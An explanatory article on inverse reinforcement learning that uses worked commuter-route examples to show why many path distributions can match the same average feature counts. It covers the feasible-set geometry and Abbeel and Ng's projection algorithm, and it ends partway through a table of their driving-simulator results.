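# Why inverse reinforcement learning is underdetermined: many path distributions match the same feature counts

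## Inferring rewards from behaviour by counting features

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent values from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a numerical score for how well things are going, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Writing down the reward is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could state this trade-off as a formula. Showing a learner how to drive is much easier, and inverse reinforcement learning starts from such demonstrations.

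The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour is older than the name "inverse reinforcement learning". Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked how to find all the performance measures for which a given rule for steering a system is optimal. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) credits Kalman with proposing the problem first, though Bellman and Kalaba (1963) had worked on a closely related one a year earlier in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. Economists took it up in the 1970s to recover people's utilities from their choices, according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they first described the set of all rewards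 for which a given behaviour is optimal. Kalman had also asked for all the solutions, so nobody in this line of work expected the data to determine a single answer.

### A road network as a decision process

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

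Road networks suit this kind of model well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. Movement is deterministic, so a left turn from a given segment always leads to the same next segment. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and no further costs arise. The Google Maps model has the same structure, and its rewards are never positive, so they can naturally be read as costs with the sign flipped. Each destination produces a slightly different decision process, but Ziebart and colleagues assume that a driver's preferences stay the same across destinations, which lets them learn from trips to many places.

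A much smaller network is enough to show how the method works. A commuter drives from home to an office and meets two junctions on the way. At the first, she takes either ten miles of interstate or the local streets. Both lead to a second junction beside a lake, where she takes either a bridge across the lake or the shore road around it. Both of these lead to the office, so she has four possible routes.

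A path is one complete sequence of states and actions, here one route from home to office. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a path that the agent took and somebody recorded for the learner. Suppose the learner has ten of them:

| Route | Interstate miles | Bridges | Trips out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate, then bridge | 10 | 1 | 2 |
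| Interstate, then shore road | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Streets, then bridge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Streets, then shore road | 0 | 0 | 6 |

States are road segments, so a commuter is in a different state when she reaches the lake from the interstate than when she reaches it from the streets, and her policy can differ between the two. Taken at face value, the record fits a policy of taking the interstate with probability 0.4, then the bridge with probability 0.5 after the interstate and 0 after the streets. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the path along the interstate and then the bridge has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or two trips in ten.

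### Rewards as weighted counts

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a textbook, uses the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly to show the problem with copying an expert's turns. A robot that has only memorised where the expert turned right has nothing to go on at an intersection the expert never visited. But if it has learned that the expert prefers higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

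General lessons like these require describing routes by their features instead of by particular streets. Features are measurable properties, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and a path's feature counts are the totals of these properties along it. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features for Pittsburgh, covering miles driven by road type, by speed category and by number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The commuter's routes have two features, interstate miles and bridges.

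The linear assumption then says how counts become rewards. Each feature has a weight, and the reward of a path is the sum of its feature counts, each multiplied by its weight. Write ζ for a path, f(ζ) for its list of feature counts and θ for the list of weights. Then

reward(ζ) = θ · f(ζ)

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". Say the commuter's weights are −1 for each interstate mile and −5 for each bridge. The interstate followed by the bridge has a reward of (−1 × 10) + (−5 × 1) = −15. The interstate followed by the shore road has −10, and the streets followed by the shore road have 0.

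Now let P(ζ) be the probability that the agent takes path ζ. The expected reward is the average of the path rewards, weighted by those probabilities, and since θ is the same for every path it comes out of the sum:

Σ P(ζ) θ · f(ζ) = θ · Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The sum on the right is the list of feature expectations, the average feature counts under the distribution P. So expected reward is the weights times the feature expectations. For the ten trips, averaging the rewards trip by trip gives (2 × −15 + 2 × −10 + 6 × 0) / 10 = −5. Averaging the counts first gives 4 interstate miles and 0.2 bridges per trip, and applying the weights gives the same expected reward, (−1 × 4) + (−5 × 0.2) = −5.

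Abbeel and Ng do the same algebra but multiply rewards by a discount factor below 1 at each step, so that later rewards count for less. The Google Maps model has no discount, so a mile near the end of a trip counts as much as a mile near the start. With or without discounting, if the reward is linear in the features, the expected reward depends on the behaviour only through its feature expectations.

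This is a strong assumption, because it means the tenth mile of interstate changes the reward by exactly as much as the first. A bridge also has the same effect whichever road led to it, so no choice of these two weights can represent a commuter who minds bridges only after a tiring stretch of interstate. A modeller could add a third feature for the combination, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

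### The matching condition

If expected reward depends only on feature expectations, an obvious plan is to make the learner's feature expectations equal to the agent's. With m demonstrations, the demonstrated average is the sum of their feature counts divided by m. Call it f̃. The matching condition is

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

with the sum running over all possible paths. P is now the unknown: the learner must find probabilities for the paths that make the two sides agree. For the commuter, that means probabilities for the four routes that add up to one and give 4 interstate miles and 0.2 bridges on average.

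*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi data, illustrates the condition with a driver's trips. If the trips over a month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges, the model should match those totals in expectation for the same starting points and destinations. If the reward is linear in those features, the model then earns the same expected reward as the driver whatever the driver's weights are, which is much of the condition's appeal.

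The demonstrated average is only an estimate from ten trips, and more trips would make it more accurate. But a year of commuting would still be reduced to two numbers, one for interstate miles and one for bridges, so even unlimited data would not resolve any ambiguity those numbers leave.

Feature matching is more than twenty years old and is still how students first learn the subject. Gammelli and colleagues introduce feature expectations first and use them in all three inverse reinforcement learning methods they present. In Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, the learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small tolerance of the expert's. Maximum margin planning searches for weights that score the expert's feature expectations above those of rival policies. The maximum entropy method makes matching an explicit constraint. Current research papers set up the problem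 similarly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the linear case as a search for weights whose optimal policy matches the expert's expected feature counts, then calls the problem "inherently ill-posed".

### Two ambiguities

"Ill-posed" can mean two things here, and people often run them together.

One ambiguity is that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. If a driver always uses the streets and the shore road, weights of −1 and −5 make that her best route, but so does any other pair of negative numbers, such as −100 and −0.01. Weights of zero also fit, since every route then ties for best. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this "degeneracy" in its abstract, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the main difficulties of the field. The ambiguity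 remains even when the behaviour is known perfectly, and Cao and colleagues prove that this holds even for agents who choose partly at random.

The commuter used three different routes over her ten trips. If every trip was optimal, all three routes must be equally good. For the interstate and the streets to be equally good when the shore road follows, the weight on interstate miles must be zero. For the bridge and the shore road to be equally good after the interstate, the weight on bridges must also be zero. The only weights that make all ten trips optimal therefore express no preference between routes. Real drivers vary their routes and make mistakes, which is one reason to fit a distribution over paths instead of looking for a single best one.

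The other ambiguity is that different behaviour can produce the same feature counts. Suppose a second commuter uses the same roads. In ten trips she takes the interstate and then the shore road four times, the streets and then the bridge twice, and the streets and then the shore road four times. Her averages are 4 interstate miles and 0.2 bridges, the same as the first commuter's. But the first commuter crosses the bridge only after the interstate, and the second only after the streets. This difference matters a great deal for predicting the next turn at the lake, and the feature counts don't capture it. Ziebart and colleagues mention a much stranger way to match the counts, a planner that packs a whole month's interstate miles and bridges into one trip spent driving in circles.

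In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues distinguished two ambiguities that arise at different steps of the inference: each policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies lead to the same feature counts. Later authors have been less careful to separate them. Gammelli and colleagues present their algorithms as ways to resolve "reward ambiguity" and describe maximum entropy as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the equations that follow concern a distribution over paths. A footnote in the Google Maps paper makes a similar slip. It describes the problem as several rewards that can induce the same trajectories, but its example of a remedy is maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced to choose among distributions over paths.

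Resolving the ambiguity over rewards does not resolve the ambiguity over behaviour, or vice versa. Suppose the learner knew that the weights were −1 and −5. The two commuters would each still average −5 a trip, so the true reward gives no reason to prefer one pattern of driving to the other. The ambiguity over behaviour is the main subject here. It also comes first, because a learner that has only feature counts must settle on a distribution over paths before it has a behaviour to explain. It must then still determine which rewards explain that behaviour.

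## Why many path distributions fit the same feature counts

The two commuters drive differently but both drive sensibly, and matching feature counts doesn't guarantee sensible driving. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues describe a planner that matches the driver's monthly totals of 136.3 interstate miles and 12 bridges. On one trip it circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses all 12 bridges, and on every other trip it avoids both interstates and bridges.

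If the driver made 100 trips that month, the averages are 1.363 interstate miles and 0.12 bridges per trip. Moving all the interstate driving into a single trip doesn't change the monthly totals, so it doesn't change the averages either (apart from the 0.3 miles that the example rounds off). Matching compares only averages, so the model still meets the condition.

The same method works for a distribution over paths on a single trip. A model can assign probability 0.99 to local streets and 0.01 to the circling route. Some months will have no circling trips and others two or three, but the expected number of interstate miles per trip will still match the demonstrations.

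### Three routes and all their matches

With only three routes, it's possible to write down every match. The numbers here are invented:

| Route | Interstate miles | Bridges | Total miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: local streets | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B: interstate and a bridge | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| C: circles on the interstate | 100 | 10 | 104 |

The driver takes A on half her trips and B on the other half, and never takes C. She averages 5 interstate miles and 0.5 bridges per trip. The learner records those two features but not total miles.

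A model that takes A 95% of the time and C 5% of the time has the same averages, since 0.05 × 100 = 5 and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. It never takes B, which the driver uses on half her trips, and it sometimes takes C, which she has never driven.

To find the other matches, write a, b and c for the probabilities of the three routes. They have to satisfy

a + b + c = 1

10b + 100c = 5

b + 10c = 0.5

The bridge equation is just the interstate equation divided by ten, so it adds nothing. That leaves two equations for three unknowns, and choosing c determines the rest:

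b = 0.5 − 10c

a = 0.5 + 9c

Since b can't be negative, c can be anything from 0 to 0.05. A few of the matches in that range:

| A | B | C | Interstate miles | Bridges | Total miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 59% | 40% | 1% | 5 | 0.5 | 10.56 |
| 77% | 20% | 3% | 5 | 0.5 | 11.68 |
| 95% | 0% | 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 12.8 |

One circling trip covers as many interstate miles and crosses as many bridges as ten trips on B. So for each circling trip the model adds, it removes ten trips on B and adds nine on the local streets.

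The two recorded averages fit every row equally well. Also recording total miles would distinguish the rows in this particular example, and maximum entropy would select the distribution with about 1% circling.

### The shape of the feasible set

The feasible distributions are all the distributions over paths that satisfy feature matching. In the three-route example, every possible distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". The feasible distributions form a line segment across this triangle, from the midpoint of the side between A and B to a point close to A on the side between A and C.

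With more than three paths, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape of the same kind. The distributions that match the feature counts still form a flat slice of it, because the constraints are linear. This slice is convex, meaning that any mixture of two matching distributions also matches. So if two different distributions match, infinitely many do.

The dimension of the set tells us how much freedom the learner has. For a finite number of paths, it is usually

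number of paths − number of independent constraints

where the constraints include the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Three routes and two independent constraints leave one dimension, which is the segment.

This formula holds when the demonstrated averages lie strictly inside the range of averages that distributions over the paths can produce. At least one matching distribution then gives every path a positive probability. Small enough changes to those probabilities won't make any of them negative, so only the equations restrict them, and each independent equation removes one direction of change.

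The first commuter's averages, 4 interstate miles and 0.2 bridges, also lie inside the achievable range. She has four routes, and her interstate miles and bridges aren't proportional, so there are three independent constraints and again one dimension. If x is the probability of the interstate followed by the bridge, every match has this form:

| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Interstate, then bridge | x |
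| Interstate, then shore road | 0.4 − x |
| Streets, then bridge | 0.2 − x |
| Streets, then shore road | 0.4 + x |

The feasible values of x run from 0 to 0.2. The first commuter is at x = 0.2 and the second is at x = 0. A third commuter at x = 0.08 would also match the feature counts, and she would be equally likely to cross the bridge whether she had taken the interstate or the streets.

Redundant features like the bridges in the three-route example also appear in real feature lists. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* gives example feature counts for a driver, ten for mileage and six for turns. The mileages by road type, by speed, and by number of lanes each add up to 5.6 miles because they cover the same driving. Two of the sixteen counts therefore follow from the others. Adding the requirement that probabilities sum to one gives at most fifteen independent constraints.

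A driver crossing a regular street grid, ten blocks east and ten blocks north, has 184,756 shortest routes. If her average feature counts lie inside the achievable range for those routes, the probability distributions over routes that satisfy all fifteen constraints form a set with more than 184,700 dimensions. Allowing detours would add more dimensions.

Each corner of the feasible set is a matching distribution that uses no more paths than there are independent constraints. Both ends of the three-route segment use two routes, and both commuters use three. Abbeel and Ng use the same result, Carathéodory's theorem, to simplify their learner. It picks one of several policies at random at the start of a trip and follows it to the end. With k features, it needs at most k + 1 policies.

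Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version for processes that end. For any policy and any d expected totals, a mixture of d + 1 deterministic policies reproduces those totals exactly, provided that no policy can keep putting off the end of the process. A cap on trip length would ensure this. For the 22 features used in Pittsburgh, 23 fixed routes are enough to reproduce the average counts between two points, however many routes the city's drivers really use. Matching 22 averages is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured the variety in people's driving.

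### Loops and policies

A real road network has more than three or four routes. Suppose route C consists of ten laps of a loop, each with ten interstate miles and one bridge. A driver could also do eleven laps, or a thousand. Each number of laps is a different path, so there are infinitely many paths and the feasible set is infinite-dimensional.

With longer loops, the model can match the driver's averages while circling less often. A route with M interstate miles and M/10 bridges produces those averages on its own if the model takes it with probability 5/M. If M is 5,000, the model takes that route on one trip in a thousand, takes local streets on the rest, and never takes B. Somebody watching it for a month would probably conclude that it never used the interstate.

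Ziebart and colleagues cap the length of the paths in their calculations, which makes the number of possible paths finite but still enormous. The Pittsburgh network has about three transitions for every road segment. If each segment had exactly three, there would be about 3.5 billion sequences of 20 transitions from any starting point. Most wouldn't end at the destination, but the number that do also grows very fast with the length of the trip.

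The ambiguity remains even if we consider only policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy can't count laps, so it can't circle exactly ten times. But it can leave the loop with probability 1/10 after each lap, which gives ten laps on average, and matching feature counts only requires the averages to match.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the average number of times it takes each action in each state. Feature expectations depend only on these averages. Given any distribution over paths with a finite average length, we can build a policy with the same occupancy measure by choosing each action in proportion to how often the distribution takes it in that state. So if the distribution matches the feature counts, the policy does too.

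Different path distributions can lead to the same policy this way, which reduces the ambiguity. We can estimate how much remains by counting the constraints on occupancy measures. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible occupancy measures with one linear equation per state. In a road network, each equation requires the traffic leaving a segment to equal the traffic entering it, allowing for the start and end of the trip. If the model can use all of Pittsburgh's 900,000 transitions and 300,000 segments on its way to the destination, these equations leave about 600,000 dimensions, and matching 22 features removes at most 22 of those.

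### When the averages leave no choice

If the three-route driver averages 0 interstate miles, only one path distribution fits, and in it the driver takes A every time. B and C both use the interstate, so any trip on either would raise the average above 0. Similarly, an average of 100 miles is possible only if the driver always takes C.

More than one distribution of routes fits any average mileage between 0 and 100. Suppose the driver takes B on every trip. Her averages are 10 miles and 1 bridge, but a model that assigns 90% probability to A and 10% to C has the same averages. Her consistency doesn't rule out that model, because her averages lie between those of A and C.

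For the same reason, no weights on these features make B strictly her best route. Under any weights, B's reward is 0.9 times A's plus 0.1 times C's, so it can equal the other two rewards but can't exceed both.

Optimal behaviour generally puts the feature averages at the boundary of the achievable range. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) explain this geometrically in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. Maximising a weighted sum of the features means moving as far as possible in the direction of the weights, which leads to the boundary.

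Matching an optimal driver is therefore much more restrictive than matching other drivers. Every match has the same expected reward as she does, which is the highest reward that any path can earn. An average can only equal the maximum if every path that contributes to it does too, so every match uses only optimal paths. If she minds interstate miles, none of the matches will circle. (The exception is weights that treat every path alike, which restrict nothing.)

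There can still be more than one optimal path. Suppose another route, A2, follows different local streets and also has no interstate miles or bridges. Any split between A and A2 then gives an average of zero. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in the street grid. If distance is the only feature and the driver always takes a shortest route, the learner can infer that it should take a shortest route, but it has no information about which of the 184,756 to take.

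Ties between routes with different counts are less of a problem. Suppose a commuter dislikes the interstate and doesn't care about bridges. She always takes the streets and crosses the bridge on 30% of her trips. Both of her routes are optimal, but the averages of 0 interstate miles and 0.3 bridges determine how often she takes each. At the edge, the dimension formula still works if we count only the paths that a matching distribution can use and the constraints that are independent on those paths. Here there are two such paths and two such constraints, so no dimensions are left.

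Matching distributions also can't differ much when the driver is nearly optimal. Suppose the best path's reward exceeds every other path's by at least g, and the driver's average reward falls short of the best by ε. Then any distribution that matches her feature counts puts a total probability of at most ε/g on the other paths, since otherwise its average reward would be lower than hers. If she takes A on 99% of trips and B on 1%, and her reward is just −1 per interstate mile, then ε is 0.1 and g is 10. A matching distribution therefore puts at most 1% probability on paths other than A, and at most 0.1% on circling.

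But this bound only helps when one path is clearly best. In a city, the best route may be only a few seconds faster than the next, which makes g tiny and the bound useless. The best route isn't always obvious even to specialists. Ziebart and colleagues asked four commercial map services for directions between the same two points in Pittsburgh and got three different routes.

### Why recorded drivers usually leave a choice

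In their other 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues write that many distributions over paths match the feature counts whenever any demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal. This is a good rule of thumb for road networks, but it isn't strictly true. A lost driver who always takes route C may be choosing a terrible route by her own standards, yet she averages 100 interstate miles, and C is the only match. The relevant question is whether any weights, other than those that treat all paths alike, would make her behaviour optimal, and weights that reward interstate driving would. If a network has few enough routes, the equations can have a single solution even when the averages are well inside the range.

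Most real data probably falls inside the range, for several reasons. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues give two in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*: the agent may be imperfect, or the reward may depend on things the learner doesn't observe.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research on how far drivers are from optimising one simple feature, travel time. Of 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers, only 35% were the fastest according to a popular route planner. The other 65% weren't necessarily mistakes, because a driver might have cared about something besides time, or known about traffic that the planner missed. Whatever the reason, a learner that records only travel time gets an average inside the achievable range.

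Haug and colleagues consider an optimal expert and a learner that sees only some of the relevant features, or combinations of them. They prove that if the missing part matters to the reward, the expert looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. Dropping a feature is like looking at a ball's shadow. Nearly every point on the ball's surface lands inside the shadow, and only a thin ring lands on its edge.

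Their proof assumes that the achievable set has a smooth boundary, like a ball. With finitely many paths, it has flat sides and corners, and a corner can land on the edge of the shadow. So an expert on a road network could still look optimal after the learner drops a feature. But her feature averages can easily fall in the interior instead. If the three-route driver always takes B for the view, and the learner doesn't record views, she averages 10 miles and 1 bridge, the same as a driver who takes A 90% of the time and C 10%.

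Haug and colleagues also give an example in which an agent matches the expert's feature count but gets the negative of the expert's expected reward. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent starts in a random cell. The expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner records only visits to the middle cell. An agent that mirrors the expert, going left and moving between the two worst cells, visits the middle cell equally often, so it matches the expert's feature count perfectly.

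Combining data from several people can also produce averages inside the range. Suppose one commuter always takes the interstate and the bridge, and another always takes the streets and the shore road. Each is consistent, and each one's route is optimal for some weights. Together they average 5 interstate miles and 0.5 bridges. A second pair, one who always takes the interstate and the shore road and one who always takes the streets and the bridge, would have the same averages without ever driving a route the first pair used.

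This matters for the taxi data because Ziebart and colleagues pooled the routes of all 25 drivers and learned one set of weights. Their survey of 21 students who drive regularly in the city suggests how much people differ. For one familiar trip with seven possible routes, no route was the favourite of more than eight students under any of the conditions surveyed, such as rush hour or fresh snow. Only six students kept the same favourite under all the conditions. The survey was small and measured stated preferences rather than actual trips, but it gives little reason to expect 25 taxi drivers to behave like a single optimal one.

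### What more demonstrations change

Abbeel and Ng calculate how many demonstrations are enough for the learner to earn almost as much reward as the expert. With k features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, it is sufficient to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations for the learner's reward to be at most ε below the expert's, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Halving ε takes four times as many demonstrations. As m grows, the guaranteed reward gets closer to the expert's, but there is no guarantee at any m that the learner will take the same paths.

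In the three-route example, the driver's interstate miles vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is therefore 1 mile after 25 trips, 0.5 miles after 100 and 0.05 miles after 10,000. If the estimate is 5.5 miles, the matching distributions form a slightly different segment, with the probability of circling anywhere from 0% to 5.5%. As the estimate approaches 5 miles, the upper end of that range approaches 5%, not 0%. With more trips, the learner can identify the segment more precisely, but it still can't determine where on the segment the driver is.

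The ambiguity can be smaller with very few trips. The chance that the driver's first three trips are all on route A is one in eight. If they are, the recorded average is 0 interstate miles, which only "always A" can match, so the learner gets a unique but wrong answer. One trip on B corrects the average and brings back the ambiguity.

Keeping data from several demonstrators separate can reduce the ambiguity over rewards. Kim and colleagues assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal. Under this assumption, each added demonstrator either shrinks the set of feasible rewards or leaves it unchanged. But no demonstrator can rule out a reward that is the same for every state and action.

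The record of trips contains information that would settle the three-route example. If the driver circled 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no circling in 100 trips would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Anyone who saw the list of routes would conclude that she circles less often than that. The learner can't draw that conclusion because it has replaced the list with two averages.

A learner could keep the list of route frequencies instead, but those are only useful for trips that people have already made many times. Ziebart and colleagues had about 13,000 taxi trips on a network of 300,000 road segments, which has around 90 billion possible pairs of start and destination. Nearly all of those pairs had no recorded routes.

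## The view that any match is good enough

A learner that keeps only average feature counts can't recover the driver's routes, but Abbeel and Ng argue that it doesn't need to. Their learner has to earn as much reward as the expert, and if the reward is linear in the features, every distribution that matches the expert's feature counts earns the same reward.

The circling model from the three-route example passes this test. With weights of −1 per interstate mile and −5 per bridge, the driver averages (−1 × 5) + (−5 × 0.5) = −7.5 a trip. The model takes route C on 5% of its trips, scoring −150 each time, and scores 0 on the rest, so it also averages −7.5. The two averages would be equal under any other pair of weights too.

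### From a feature gap to a reward gap

In practice a learner only gets close to a match, so Abbeel and Ng bound what a near miss can cost. Write F for the learner's feature expectations, f̃ for the driver's and θ for her true weights, which the learner doesn't know. The difference in expected reward is

|θ · F − θ · f̃| = |θ · (F − f̃)| ≤ ‖θ‖ × ‖F − f̃‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The equality follows from collecting terms. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If you multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results, the total is never more than the product of the two lists' lengths.

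Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so ‖θ‖ is at most 1 too. This only sets the unit of reward, since halving every weight doesn't change what the driver prefers. The result is

reward gap ≤ ‖F − f̃‖

Suppose a learner averages 5.3 interstate miles and 0.6 bridges, while the driver averages 5 and 0.5. The feature gap is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32. If the true weights are −0.6 and −0.4, the learner's average reward is 0.22 lower than the driver's. For any weights of length 1 or less, the two rewards differ by at most 0.32.

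The bound is also tight. In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021) let each weight take any value from −1 to 1 and prove that the largest possible reward gap then equals the sum of the absolute feature differences, here 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. So to guarantee the driver's reward whatever her weights, a learner has to match her feature counts, and also copying her routes would not improve the guarantee.

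Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* about language models that learn from example answers. A maths question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation, and a model only has to produce one of them. In their extreme example, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner can get full marks without seeing any demonstrations. But if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations is enough to reproduce a particular expert's habits. Copying an expert's behaviour can therefore be much harder than earning the same reward, and the extra work is wasted if only reward matters.

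### The projection algorithm

Finding a match isn't trivial, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Abbeel and Ng avoid listing them by using an ordinary planner, which takes a reward and returns the best policy for it. The simpler of their two algorithms, the projection method, works like this:

1. Start with any policy. This is the whole mixture so far.
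2. Subtract the mixture's feature expectations from the expert's, and use the differences as weights.
3. Ask the planner for the best policy under those weights.
4. Add that policy to the mixture, in the proportion that brings the mixture's feature expectations closest to the expert's.
5. Stop if the remaining gap is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Each feature's weight is positive if the mixture has too little of that feature and negative if it has too much. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, call such weights a "witness", because no other weights of the same length give a larger difference in reward between expert and learner. Abbeel and Ng describe this step as guessing the expert's reward, but warn that the guess may be wrong. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares it to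 training a classifier to tell the expert from the learner, which is probably the better description.

The other algorithm, the max-margin method, picks the weights under which the expert outperforms all the earlier policies by the largest margin. It requires a more complicated optimiser but has the same guarantees.

### Three starts on three routes

In the three-route example, the projection method finds an exact match after one call to the planner, whichever route it starts from:

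| Starting route | Weights on interstate miles and bridges | Planner returns | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: local streets | 5 and 0.5 | C | 95% A, 5% C |
| B: interstate and a bridge | −5 and −0.5 | A | 50% A, 50% B |
| C: circles on the interstate | −95 and −9.5 | A | 95% A, 5% C |

The mixture starts as A alone, with no interstate miles and no bridges, so the weights are the driver's averages, 5 for miles and 0.5 for bridges. Under these weights A scores 0, B scores 50.5 and C scores 505. The planner returns C, and giving C a 5% share of the mixture brings its averages to exactly 5 miles and 0.5 bridges.

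If the algorithm starts from B, the mixture has too much of both features, so the weights are negative and the planner returns A. An even split between A and B then matches the driver's feature counts. The driver happens to behave this way, but the algorithm can't detect that and would also have accepted the circling mixture.

The first policy can also pick one of the three routes at random. It then averages about 37 interstate miles, the planner returns A, and the final mixture is 91% A, 4.5% B and 4.5% C. In general, the planner adds A if the first policy averages more than 5 interstate miles, and C if it averages fewer. So if a cautious designer starts with a policy that avoids the interstate, the planner adds C, the route that drives in circles on it.

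The planner never returns B in these runs. As shown earlier, no weights make B strictly the best route, so B can enter the mixture only as part of the starting policy.

This also happens outside the three-route example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the achievable feature expectations as a many-sided solid whose corners all come from deterministic policies. Maximising a weighted sum over this solid leads to a corner, unless there is a tie. A route that compromises between two extremes usually isn't at a corner, so the planner generally won't return it, even if the expert takes it every day.

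Zahavy and colleagues also show that the projection method is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a general optimisation technique from 1956. They speed it up with "away steps", which take weight off policies the mixture doesn't need. These steps wouldn't stop the circling, because starting from A, the mixture already matches exactly after one round, and C is needed for the match.

Turning the mixture into a single policy doesn't help either. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) do this in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* while keeping the occupancy measure the same. If C is ten laps of a loop, the converted policy still enters the loop on 5% of trips. Because it can't count laps, it goes round more than ten times on about a third of those trips. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy can be very different from the expert's.

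### How many rounds and demonstrations

Larger problems take more rounds. With k features scaled as before, a discount factor γ and a tolerance ε, Abbeel and Ng prove that both of their algorithms stop after a number of rounds at most proportional to

(k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

Halving the tolerance therefore raises the limit about fourfold. Zahavy and colleagues remove the logarithm. With away steps, their limit grows only with log(1/ε), though it also depends on the shape of the achievable set. For trips with a maximum length, they replace 1/(1 − γ) with that length.

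These limits assume that the learner knows the expert's averages. The formula in the previous section gives the number of demonstrations needed to estimate them. With 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a loss of at most a tenth of the highest conceivable total reward.

### What the experiments measured

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer. In one, an agent moved around a 128 by 128 grid, and each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending it in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave the learner one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a reward, and the expert followed the best policy for those rewards.

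Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three simpler ones. The first copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule per region, either to take the expert's most common action there or to choose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Abbeel and Ng's method approached the expert's reward after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the alternatives needed. The region-based rules never reached it, however much data they had, because one rule per region is too crude.

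This is good evidence that matching feature counts earns reward efficiently when its assumptions hold, and here they held by design. The features captured everything that mattered, and the expert was optimal. As the previous section explained, any policy that matches an optimal expert's feature counts is also optimal, so this setup could not have produced anything like the circling planner. Abbeel and Ng also scored each run by the best policy in the set their algorithm produced, and a learner that doesn't know the true reward couldn't pick out that policy by itself.

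Their other experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at 56 miles per hour, faster than the surrounding traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. One author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, from "nice", which put avoiding collisions first, to "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The learner recorded 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, Abbeel and Ng looked through the resulting policies and chose one for each style.

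They report that the learner qualitatively reproduced all five styles. There was no true reward to score it against, but they did publish feature expectations, which are roughly shares of driving time:

| Feature | Nice, demonstrated | Nice, learned | Nasty, demonstrated | Nasty, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | 0.01% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
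| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 47.0% | 57.6% |

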